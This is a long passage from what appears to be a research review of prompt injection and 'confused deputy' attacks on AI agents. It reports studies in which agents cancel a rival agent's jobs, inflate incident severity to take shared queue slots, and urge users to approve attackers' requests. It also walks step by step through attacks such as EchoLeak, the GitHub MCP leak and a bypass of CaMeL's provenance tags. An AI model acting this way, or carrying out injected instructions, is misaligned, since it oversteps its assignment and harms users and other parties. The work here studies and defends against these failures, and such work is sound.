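In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) tested two agents without prompt injection. The agents ran the same model and shared a simulated system for testing and releasing software. Each was assigned in writing to look after its own release, but their shared role also let either cancel the other's jobs. Kanchi counted an act as a violation if the system permitted it, the agent's assignment did not cover it, and it changed something belonging to the other agent.

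Kanchi varied whether the agents' rewards were competitive, whether the actions listed for an agent included one against the other agent's release, and whether the list stated the gain from that action. The table gives the number of runs with a violation, out of 52 for each combination.

| Reward | Action against the other agent | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
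| Independent | Listed without its payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed with its payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed without its payoff | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with its payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same permissions in every row, and the tool for cancelling the other's jobs was always available. Listing the action amounts to designation because it points the agent to a particular resource. These agents rarely looked for a resource outside their assignment, but they often acted on one that the software had pointed out. In a smaller test with a simulated queue of security incidents, however, GLM-5 committed a violation in one of ten runs without the listing.

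No outside party asked for any of this, so it is overreach and not evidence about confused deputies. But Kanchi also describes an insider who deliberately widens the list so that the damage looks like the agent's own doing. That would be misdirection, even though the agent would see the same list and presumably behave the same way.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, committed no violations in 100 runs across both environments. Their explanations for this mostly cited harm or fairness (about 88%) and much less often whose work it was (about 28%). A model that declines because an act looks harmful may still be misdirected by a harmless-looking request from someone with no right to make it.

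Kanchi then added a check that refused any act on a resource outside the agent's assignment. Without the check, the other agent in the incident queue had missed avoidable deadlines in 14 of 40 runs with DeepSeek and 15 of 40 with Sonnet 4.5. With it, the other agent missed none. An agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident, and the queue would then take a shared slot from the other agent and give it to the one that exaggerated. The queue itself looks like a confused deputy here, though Kanchi doesn't call it one. The agent could no longer reassign the slot itself, but it got the queue to do so by supplying a false value, much as in Rajani and colleagues' value attack.

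### One request under several permissions

An agent's choice is easy to confuse with its result, as the list of approved addresses in *Silent Egress* shows. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separates the two with a method called paired replay. The model reads the attacker's text and makes one request. The experimenter saves that request, resets the simulated service, and submits it again under different credentials. Any difference in the outcome must come from the permissions, because the model chose only once.

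Five small models ran ten times on each of 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. One of the four credentials was a broad token. The other three were limited to the actions and resources that the user's task required, and their technical differences did not affect the result. The table covers the valid decisions that models made after reading the attacker's text.

| Model | Valid decisions | Requests outside the task | Carried out with the broad token | Carried out with a limited credential |
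|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 0 |
| Total | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 | 0 |

There are two ways to compute an attack success rate from these totals. Counting every request outside the task gives

$$\frac{2054}{6374} \approx 32.2\%$$

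and counting only those that the service carried out with the broad token gives

$$\frac{1649}{6374} \approx 25.9\%$$

The other 405 requests failed for reasons unrelated to permissions. Which model looks worst depends on the measure. Gemma made more requests outside the task than Llama 3.1 did, but the service carried out more of Llama's.

To find the share of attempts that used permissions the task did not need, we divide the attempts that went beyond the task's permissions by all attempts:

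$$\frac{2054}{2054} = 100\%$$

This is true by design, because Hagverdiyev counted a request as an attempt only if the task did not require it. The zeros in the last column were also to be expected, as Hagverdiyev acknowledges, because the limited credentials blocked exactly the requests that the study defined as violations.

An outsider directed nearly all of these acts. In 800 control runs with ordinary text in place of the attacker's, the service carried out only one such request after the model had read the text. So these results are evidence about case 1. The limited credentials, the remedy for a Trojan horse, stopped the harm without anyone working out whose request it was.

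The 100% also reflects the experiment's exclusion of attacks that need only the permissions the task requires. If Ana asks her assistant to send Ben a document, the assistant needs permission to send mail, and Mallory may be able to influence which document it picks. Hagverdiyev saw something similar in an early trial, where an agent made a legitimate payment twice and the limited credential allowed both payments.

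### A stranger's data in the user's voice

Some permission controls set what an agent may do based on the user's request. If the user asks how much they spent in March, Progent, one such control, can write a policy that lets the agent read transactions but not transfer money. The policy then blocks the transfer if a hidden instruction tells the agent to send money. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that this protection can fail in long conversations.

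When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can process, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary into the conversation as a message from the user. A security control that reads the latest user message may therefore treat a summary of other people's text as the user's own words.

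In the main test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and stated a different account number, but contained no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The attack counted as a success if the new policy permitted a payment to the attacker's account. Policies based on the summary permitted this in 290 of 320 cases (91%), and policies based on the user's own messages never did. When GPT-5.5 wrote the policies, the rate for those based on summaries fell to 59%. When GPT-5.4 mini then acted under such policies, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

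A smaller comparison shows that the label on the summary causes the difference. The policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 runs when the summary was labelled as the user's message, and in none of 28 when it was labelled as a tool's output.

Better summaries would help only partly. Newer models flagged the attacker's details as suspicious in 219 of 220 summaries that kept details from an injected instruction, but they rarely flagged a bare account number. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any control that sees only text:

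$$p_L - p_A \le TV$$

Here $p_L$ is the chance that the control accepts a value from a legitimate record, $p_A$ is the chance that it accepts one from a forgery, and $TV$ is again a distance, this time between the two kinds of text. If the attacker copies the format of a real notice perfectly, $TV$ is 0 and the control must accept both equally often. The paper's solution is to give the control only authenticated messages from the user, while the agent still reads the summary. With this change, none of the attacker's actions went through in 40 attacked runs.

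In the rent test, the user wanted the rent paid and the attacker chose the account, as in Close's file-copying example. Fei and colleagues call it a confused-deputy pattern when such text is read as the user's request. The deputy is arguably the control rather than the agent, because the control has the power to permit payments and permitted one to an account the attacker chose.

Fei and colleagues changed Progent to write a new policy for each request. Progent normally writes one policy per session, which a later summary can't alter. But with a single policy, agents completed the second task in only 7 of 60 cases, compared with 41 when each request had its own policy.

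### Forged approvals between agents

Systems with several agents often fit the narrow reading, because developers give the agents different permissions. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a Researcher retrieves documents, a Validator reviews proposed actions, and an Executor can change an email database. The Researcher and the Validator ran on Gemma 4 31B. The team ran 60 tasks three times each. Of these tasks, 24 called for actions that the system's policy forbade, which gave 72 trials involving forbidden actions.

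If the Researcher gets the Executor to change the database, a component that lacks a permission has used another component that has it. This is closer to case 2 than to case 1 because the Researcher, like the employee, is an accepted participant whose messages the system is supposed to process. Siu and colleagues' condition fits only if we treat the Researcher as the logged-in user.

In one attack, a document that the Researcher retrieved contained a forged approval, which the Researcher passed on in its summary. The attack counted as successful against the Validator if the Validator approved a forbidden task, and it approved none of the 72. But it also blocked 59% of the permitted tasks, apparently because the forgery made it more likely to block any task. (*DelegationBench* mentions another study in which models judging a proposed action wrongly blocked authorised work far more often than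 they allowed unsafe work.) Safin and colleagues then tried a filter that removed forged approvals before they reached the Validator. With the filter, the Validator blocked far fewer permitted tasks but approved about 3 of the 72 forbidden ones, which a separate check at the Executor stopped.

The other attack succeeded every time when the Executor had no checks of its own. Safin and colleagues replaced the Validator with a routine that always forged an approval, so the attack did not involve persuading a model. The Executor worked as designed, as Tymshare's compiler did. The result shows that an Executor that trusts approvals will act on a forged one, but not that a lower-privilege agent can persuade a higher-privilege one to act.

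When the attacker had the key for signing approvals, checking the signature did not stop the attack, and only a separate check of whether the action was allowed did. Ana's mail server has a similar problem when it checks her token.

### What the rates cannot settle

All of these rates depend on the attacks the experimenters chose. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3.77% of OpenAI's indirect attacks, but took an unauthorised action in 11.7% of Zhang and colleagues' paired runs with malicious text. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different things, so neither figure is the model's true rate. Tests in simulated mailboxes and banks also can't show how often such attacks happen in deployed products, which requires reports of actual incidents.

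None of these studies varied whether the user who started the task also had the permission that the agent used, which is what separates the narrow reading from the broad one. An experimenter could do this by sending Mallory's email to an assistant with Ana's own token, and then to one with a service account that can open files Ana can't. The assistant might well obey Mallory equally often in both cases, because the model's inputs don't include its permissions unless someone describes them in the text. Even if it did, someone who holds the narrow reading would count confused deputies only in the second set of runs, while someone who holds the broad reading would count them in both.

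## Audits and tests of permission controls

If an injected agent is a confused deputy, remedies for confused deputies should also protect it. Engineers have built several such remedies for agents. If one fixes case 2 but not case 1, that suggests the two cases have different causes. A remedy's success is weaker evidence than its failure, because a control that blocks enough activity will stop any attack. For example, switching off outgoing mail would protect Ana's contract whatever was wrong with her assistant.

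### Acting with the user's permissions

Siu and colleagues say the fault in the salary case is that the agent used its own elevated permissions when it should have used the user's. The obvious fix is to make the HR assistant query the database with the employee's permissions. The usual way to do this is OAuth Token Exchange (IETF *RFC 8693*), which produces the on-behalf-of tokens that name both the user and the agent.

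These tokens can also list the whole chain of acting parties when one agent passes work to another, and can restrict who may act for whom, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes. But McGuinness (2026) writes in a draft standard, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the relationship across token types.

Naming both parties achieves nothing unless the service takes both into account when it decides. Vinay Thakker, who runs technology at the company KloudStax, recommends in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* that an agent working for one person should be able to do only what both it and that person may do:

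$$P_{effective} = P_{user} \cap P_{agent}$$

In case 2, the HR assistant is allowed to read everyone's salaries but the employee isn't, so reading them is outside the overlap of their permissions and the database blocks it. This fixes the problem completely, however the employee words the request, and doesn't require anyone to know anything about the model.

In case 1, Ana and her assistant are both allowed to send the contract to anyone, so the overlap between their permissions includes sending it to Mallory. The mail server's log would correctly show that the assistant acted for Ana, but that wouldn't stop the contract from reaching Mallory. In case 5, the overlap protects only the customer records that Ana can't read herself.

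*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It treats every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy, and holds that limiting the agent to the intersection of the chain rules the problem out structurally. That is right on the narrow reading. But in case 1 the chain consists of Ana and her assistant, and Mallory isn't in it. Suppose we put her in:

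$$P_{Ana} \cap P_{assistant} \cap P_{Mallory}$$

If the intersection includes Mallory, the forwarding fails, because she isn't allowed to send mail from Ana's account. But to include her, the system would have to know that her email influenced the call, and a delegation record doesn't contain that information. The system would also have to leave Ben out of the intersection in case 3, where Ana endorsed his request.

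Some agents, such as one that sorts support tickets from every customer, have no single user whose permissions can be overlapped with their own. Thakker would give that agent its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. He also recommends keeping credentials in a proxy, but calls a proxy that attaches them to whatever the agent requests "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". He is using the term in its broad sense there, although the overlap he recommends fixes only the narrow problem.

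### Checking each call against the task

*Bounded Agents* points out that a token for reading documents and sending email contains no rule against using the two together to leak confidential data. Protecting Ana would require permissions that fit her task and a check on the details of each call.

Mellafe Zuvic audited whether popular software for building agents does this by default. The audit distinguishes "capability gating", which determines the tools an agent has, from per-call authorisation, which determines whether a particular call may run with the values the model has filled in. ("Capability" here means an available tool, not the unforgeable reference that Hardy wanted.) The audit covered specific versions of the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service.

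LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all restrict the tools a model can use, but by default none of them checks the values the model passes to those tools. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool the model has named, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. A developer can attach code that observes the call, but that code's return value doesn't block it. LlamaIndex also finds the tool and passes on the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the types of operation and the scope of the account key, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and redirect address the model chose.

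Developers can add such checks themselves, so the audit doesn't show that any particular product lacks them. Mellafe Zuvic reports no vulnerability in the three systems and could not examine what Stripe's remote service does.

The audit's worked example is the agent that may change the account where a merchant receives its money. In a test with LangChain's normal code, a fixed output stood in for a hijacked model and requested a change to the attacker's account. The mock payment system made the change. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same request through ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and applies these checks in order:

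1. The tool must be on the operator's list. Changing the payout account is on it, so the request continues.
2. Each restricted argument must have an approved value. The operator has approved one account, the merchant's own, so ScopeGate refuses the attacker's and stops here.
3. The amount of a payment or refund must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, an action with outside effects must come with a trusted key that limits accidental repeats.
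5. ScopeGate refuses any call that has not passed every check, including one that causes an error.

Hostile text can change the account in the request but not the list of approved accounts. This protection depends on keeping the model from influencing the list, and Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the list may come from a model's output, even indirectly.

ScopeGate doesn't check who caused a call. Even if the merchant really had moved to another bank, ScopeGate would refuse the new account until the operator approved it. Hardy rejected a similar fix for the compiler because customers had good reasons to write to files that nobody could list in advance. A list suits payout accounts because a merchant has few of them and seldom changes them. It would work much less well for Ana's outgoing mail, since she often writes to new people.

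The same paper reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised call when hostile text presented it as part of the user's task. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models of the kind companies use for high-volume work, and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini attempted the call in every trial and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none, though some flagships also had high rates. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted the unauthorised act in 2.7% of trials when the text was a plain demand, and in 45.9% when the text made the act look necessary for the task. But the same change lowered the rate for Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, from 24% to 4% in Spanish. All of these figures count attempts in a sandbox, so they measure the models and not the permission controls.

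ScopeGate let through none of 48 prepared evasions, which included altered spellings, invisible characters and strange amounts. An earlier version had accepted a value meaning "not a number", which passed a simple comparison with the ceiling. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 was told the reason for each refusal and had 40 tries at getting around ScopeGate. It made 29 unauthorised requests, nine malformed ones and two harmless ones, and ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised requests. In a separate control test, ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

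Ten calls are too few to show that the gate rarely gets in the way. If it wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls, it would still pass such a test about 6% of the time:

$$0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$$

One person wrote the gate, the attempts to evade it and the benchmark, and no real money moved. The zeros in the results mostly show that checking a value against a list works when the list is correct.

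*Delegation Without Trust* reached a similar conclusion about a partly different set of systems. It ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and reviewed the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol. The first three put no built-in limits on a hijacked agent. The protocol's rules do somewhat better, for example by tying each token to one server. The paper also compared nine identity and delegation standards with eight requirements, and no standard met all eight. The requirements include that permissions can only narrow when one agent hands work to another, and that something other than the model makes the decision. Practice may be worse than the standards. The paper cites a survey of 7,973 live servers for the protocol, over 40% of which offered tools without any authentication.

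Its remedy is a broker that issues each sub-agent a new token limited to its subtask. In 2,000 simulated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with an ordinary shared token and an average of 1.5 with the broker's token. The low average follows from that limit. The authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they haven't yet tested the broker with a live model.

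The paper lists the confused deputy among the threats that the broker blocks. But by the paper's own definition the agent is authorised, so a broker that checks authority must allow the act. The broker can help only by narrowing the agent's permissions to exclude the unintended act. If sending mail is one of the 1.5 remaining actions, Mallory can still have the agent do it.

How well this works depends on how closely a grant can follow the user's request. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested this with agents that operated a browser where the user was already signed in. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page, and a note on the page led the agent to approve a third party's access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish the setup tasks in a guide, and the guide supplied a web address that would receive the account's billing events.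 Without a defence, the agent completed the unauthorised act in all 73 attack runs. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorise an approval, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded.

Hossen then had the system record the account or address named in the user's task before the agent opened any page, and had the service compare each request with that record. The agents still sent the attacker's request in all 70 attack runs, sometimes repeatedly, and the service refused it every time. The service accepted the request in all 73 runs in which the user had named the action. In one variation, the user asked for access to an archive account, but the page contained a request for access to the main one. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the page's request in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and declined in all eight.

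This is fairly good evidence that the broad reading is useful. Hossen calls the agent a confused deputy because the user's session supplies the authority and the page designates what to use it on, and that diagnosis suggested where to put the check. The check would also prevent the failure in case 1, because Ana's request for a summary names no recipient and the mail server would therefore refuse to forward anything.

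Turning an ordinary request into a list of permitted acts is difficult in practice. Hossen's program recognised only the two forms of request used in the experiment. In the setup scenario, the user wanted an address registered but hadn't said which one, so the service refuses any address the guide supplies, even a legitimate one, until the user repeats the request with the address included. Every guide in the experiment that listed an address listed the attacker's, so the results don't show how often such refusals would annoy users.

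### Tracking who influenced each value

Sometimes the user wants outside text to supply a detail. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send Bob the time of a meeting and to find his address in the team's chat channel. She can't give the address in advance, so the system has to let the channel supply the address but nothing else.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known attempt at this. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Applied to Ana's request, the steps are:

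1. A "privileged" model reads Ana's request, but none of the messages, and writes a short program: read the channel, find Bob's address, send him the time.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the messages, a "quarantined" model reads them. It has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an address.
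4. The interpreter tags that value with where it came from and who may read it, and keeps track of the tags as the program uses the value.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

(CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, the sort of usage that Miller objected to on the mailing list.)

In case 1, the privileged model would write a program that reads the inbox and summarises it. The program would have no forwarding step, and Mallory couldn't add one because the privileged model never sees her email, but she could still make the summary false. Mallory could do more with Ana's request about Bob, by posting a message that gives her own address as his. The program would then have the steps Ana wanted but the wrong address. The tag shows that the address came from the channel, so a policy against untrusted recipients would stop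 the outgoing message, but it would also do so if the address really were Bob's.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured this trade-off by rerunning CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. They compared it with Randori, their own agent, which also tracks provenance. The table covers the two models they ran both systems on, and counts only the attack runs that finished.

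| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

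With its policies on, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 37.5% of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss in task completion on AgentDojo as comparatively modest and worth the better security. The disagreement probably stems largely from whether the policies are on and which tasks one counts, since banking tasks often involve acting on a bill or file that somebody else wrote. CaMeL was also significantly slower in *ToolFence*'s (2026) tests than defences that only filter text or add instructions.

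Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack required a step that no sensible program for the user's task would contain, as in case 1. Keeping outside text away from the planner is generally enough to stop these attacks, even without tags. In the other 47, the program already used the tool the attacker wanted, as in the example with Bob's address, and only the tags and policies could help.

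In one of the failures with the policies off, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's text could trigger any of them. This gave the file's author back the control over the agent's actions that CaMeL is meant to remove.

Rajani and colleagues proved that full provenance tracking stops attacks that capabilities and partial tracking miss. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) comes close to testing this theorem on CaMeL. Its attacks forge data instead of giving instructions. For example, they imitate the marks that separate fields, so that the quarantined model extracts the wrong value. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with the two models separated but no tracking, and 23.1% with ordinary tracking. Strict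 tracking, which also follows a value's influence on which steps run, lowered the rate to zero. These results fit the theorem, although the paper warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real settings.

A theorem about a small language also doesn't guarantee that a real interpreter is correct. Garby and colleagues found a way to get a secret past CaMeL's tags. A program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the marker, so CaMeL never tags it as secret, and the program can send an email that depends on the marker. Randori runs in a language whose tracking Garby and colleagues proved sound with a machine-checked proof.

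Randori completes more tasks than CaMeL with policies partly because its planner can write endorsements into the program. These work much like the endorsed steps in Rajani and colleagues' definition. The planner has to write them before any outside text arrives, so Mallory can't ask for one. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 tasks with endorsements and 26 without them.

Both successful attacks on Randori came from the same combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a text file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the endorsement, Randori blocks the attack, but it also can't make a legitimate payment from such a file. The CaMeL paper describes the same case and excludes it from the threats the system covers. Garby and colleagues call such cases the "semantic limit" of defences that track information.

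CaMeL's successors mostly extend it in other ways. *CaMeLoT* checks the whole program before it runs. If a company's policy forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval, CaMeL detects a missing approval only when it reaches the disconnection step, whereas *CaMeLoT* rejects the program beforehand and gives the planner the faulty path to repair. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to groups of agents, where an injection can spread from one agent to another.

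*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the separation of the two models to agents that operate a screen. It also notes that the design can't handle tasks in which the untrusted data specifies the steps. "Deal with my inbox" is one such task, because nobody can write the program until they know what the emails ask for.

### Asking a person to confirm

An endorsement in a program is a model's guess about what Ana would accept, but the assistant could ask her instead. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, considers confused-deputy behaviour the main security risk in this work. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes the survey's proposed safeguard, in which the model may investigate and draft a change but can't carry it out. A gate outside the model's control applies automatic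 checks, requires a person to approve any change that could do widespread damage, and puts changes into effect in stages that operators can reverse.

In case 1, Ana would see a request to forward her contract to a stranger and would probably refuse, since she had asked for a summary. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example. A user asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is the right recipient and the agent is allowed to send files, but the request doesn't show what the file contains.

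They had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four interfaces.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
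| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, results were 7.9 percentage points better than with the plain log, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 worse. Even with the best interface, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. In the same paper, an automatic monitor that tracked what each file contained detected 89.2% of 120 violations. The people and the monitor faced different tests, so their results aren't directly comparable.

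People at work probably do worse at reviewing permission requests than volunteers in a 20-minute study. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. The company also had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and testers in an artificial project had less to lose than people working on their own code. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue.

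The design of permission requests is one reason user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user's settings had approved the action automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of single requests. Plans may be easier to judge, but users may also reject them for reasons unrelated to safety.

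Asking a person to confirm an agent's action is even less reliable if the attacker's text has also shaped what the person believes. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent that was helping the participant choose a candidate. Across all the tasks, only 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong. Technical experts were sometimes easier to mislead, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

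Hossen's browser agents did something similar, though the experiment was not designed to test for it. After the service refused the attacker's request, 49 of 53 final reports in the account-access scenario listed approving the request as a next step for the user. A user who followed this advice would approve the request themselves, and the service would accept the approval.

If Ana presses that button, her assistant uses her permissions with her endorsement. The attack is then ordinary deception, much like clickjacking, carried out through her assistant without its knowledge. But her approval covers only what she knowingly approved. In the invoice example, the user agreed to send the auditor a report without knowing that it contained the full invoices. The agent that sends them is still using the user's permissions for something the user forbade.

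### Choices the task leaves open

None of these controls would stop the attack in the following example. Ana's company has approved two furniture suppliers, one of which belongs to Mallory. Ana asks her AI assistant to compare their quotes for 200 chairs and pay a deposit to the supplier with the better one. Mallory's quote contains a hidden instruction for AI systems to recommend her firm, and the assistant pays her firm even though the other quote is better.

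Ana is allowed to pay either supplier, so the overlap of permissions includes the payment. Both accounts are on the approved list, and the deposit is below the ceiling. A system that tracks provenance has to let the quotes influence the choice, because the task is to compare them. If the assistant asks Ana to confirm, she sees a payment to an approved supplier and a plausible reason for it.

Careful design can shrink this remainder. The quarantined model could extract only prices and delivery dates, and the program could compare them. The model would then make no recommendation for Mallory's hidden line to influence, although the line might still corrupt a price or date. This approach works less well if Ana also cares about comfort or appearance, which require judgment.

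On the narrow reading, the assistant is not a confused deputy, because Ana could have made the payment herself. On the broad reading, which depends on what she endorsed, it is one even though every permission check was correct. Ana wanted the choice to depend on the suppliers' prices and terms, and she did not agree to let a supplier make it. By obeying the hidden line, the assistant spends the company's money on the instructions of someone who had no right to direct it.

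Suppose instead that the quote contains no hidden line, but Mallory lies about her delivery date. The assistant compares the quotes as Ana asked and pays the wrong supplier. A careful human buyer might have done the same. This is fraud, and calling the assistant a confused deputy would not help explain it, because the assistant used its permission as Ana intended but relied on a false delivery date.

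Whether an agent that follows the file with payment instructions is a confused deputy depends on what the user meant. Someone who says "pay as this file says" usually has a particular author in mind, such as a landlord or a colleague. If Mallory has replaced the contents, the user hasn't endorsed her instructions, and the agent that pays her is a confused deputy on the broad reading. A system could catch this by checking who wrote the file, without judging whether the text looks suspicious. If the user would accept instructions from anyone able to edit the file, then the user has let Mallory choose, however unwisely, and the agent is not a confused deputy.

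Knowing who wrote the quote doesn't help in the chairs example, because Mallory was supposed to write it. The hidden line and the false delivery date each lead to the same payment to the same approved account. An auditor could tell the two apart by rerunning the comparison several times without the hidden line.

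## Reported incidents and how each should be classified

An auditor can rerun an agent's comparison only with access to the agent and its records. After an incident in a real product, everyone else relies on what the finder or the vendor publishes. These accounts usually include how the attacker got in. They can be less clear about whose permissions were used to do the damage and whether the user could have done the same thing without the agent. The choice between the narrow and broad readings depends on those two facts.

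### A stranger's text and the user's own access

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is probably the closest public match to case 1. Copilot answers a worker's questions using their mail, files and other company data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim published its findings in June. An attacker only had to email the worker. Once Copilot retrieved the email, instructions in it could make Copilot send private data to the attacker.

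In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) classed EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In the usual version, the agent reads hostile text, fetches private data and writes it into a web link, and the attacker's server receives the data when the user clicks the link. EchoLeak didn't require the user to do anything in particular.

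The data came from the Microsoft 365 services connected to the user's account. The user could have opened it and mailed it to anyone, so Copilot was a confused deputy on the broad reading but not on the narrow one. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Aim's researchers as objecting that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. They were judging access by the sender's permissions rather than the user's, as the broad reading does.

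Microsoft said that no attacker had exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft patched the vulnerability, but similar attacks on its assistants remained possible. In July 2026, Willison described a finding by Håkon Måløy about Copilot for Word in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. Hidden instructions in a source document could alter the document a user was writing and then copy themselves into it, where they could affect the next person who used it as a source. Microsoft had had 144 days to work on the problem, but no available fix covered the whole class of attack.

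Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates a similar leak through GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. The user in the demonstration had connected Claude Desktop to his GitHub account through GitHub's official tool server, the software that lets an agent operate the account. It worked like this:

1. The attacker posted a bug report in the user's public repository, as anyone may, and included instructions for AI agents.
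2. The user asked Claude to look at the open bug reports there.
3. Claude read the attacker's report, fetched information from the private repositories, and published it in a proposed change to the public one.

The published text included the names of private projects, the user's salary and his plan to move to South America. This was a demonstration account, so no real victim lost anything. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private repositories because the tool server works on the user's account. The attacker could read none of this information, but the user could have read and published all of it himself, so this case also fits only the broad reading.

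Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Choosing that setting doesn't mean the user agrees to publish whatever someone requests in a bug report.

In July 2026, Manifold Security disclosed a comparable weakness in Microsoft's tool server for Azure DevOps, a platform for managing code and planning software projects. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that hidden instructions could lead a coding agent to sensitive information through the developer's own permissions. Because the agent would be using the developer's access to follow someone else's instructions, this case also fits the broad reading and not the narrow one. The disclosure came more than a year after the GitHub one and involved a different product team's server, so one careless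 piece of code can't explain both.

### The Instagram support assistant

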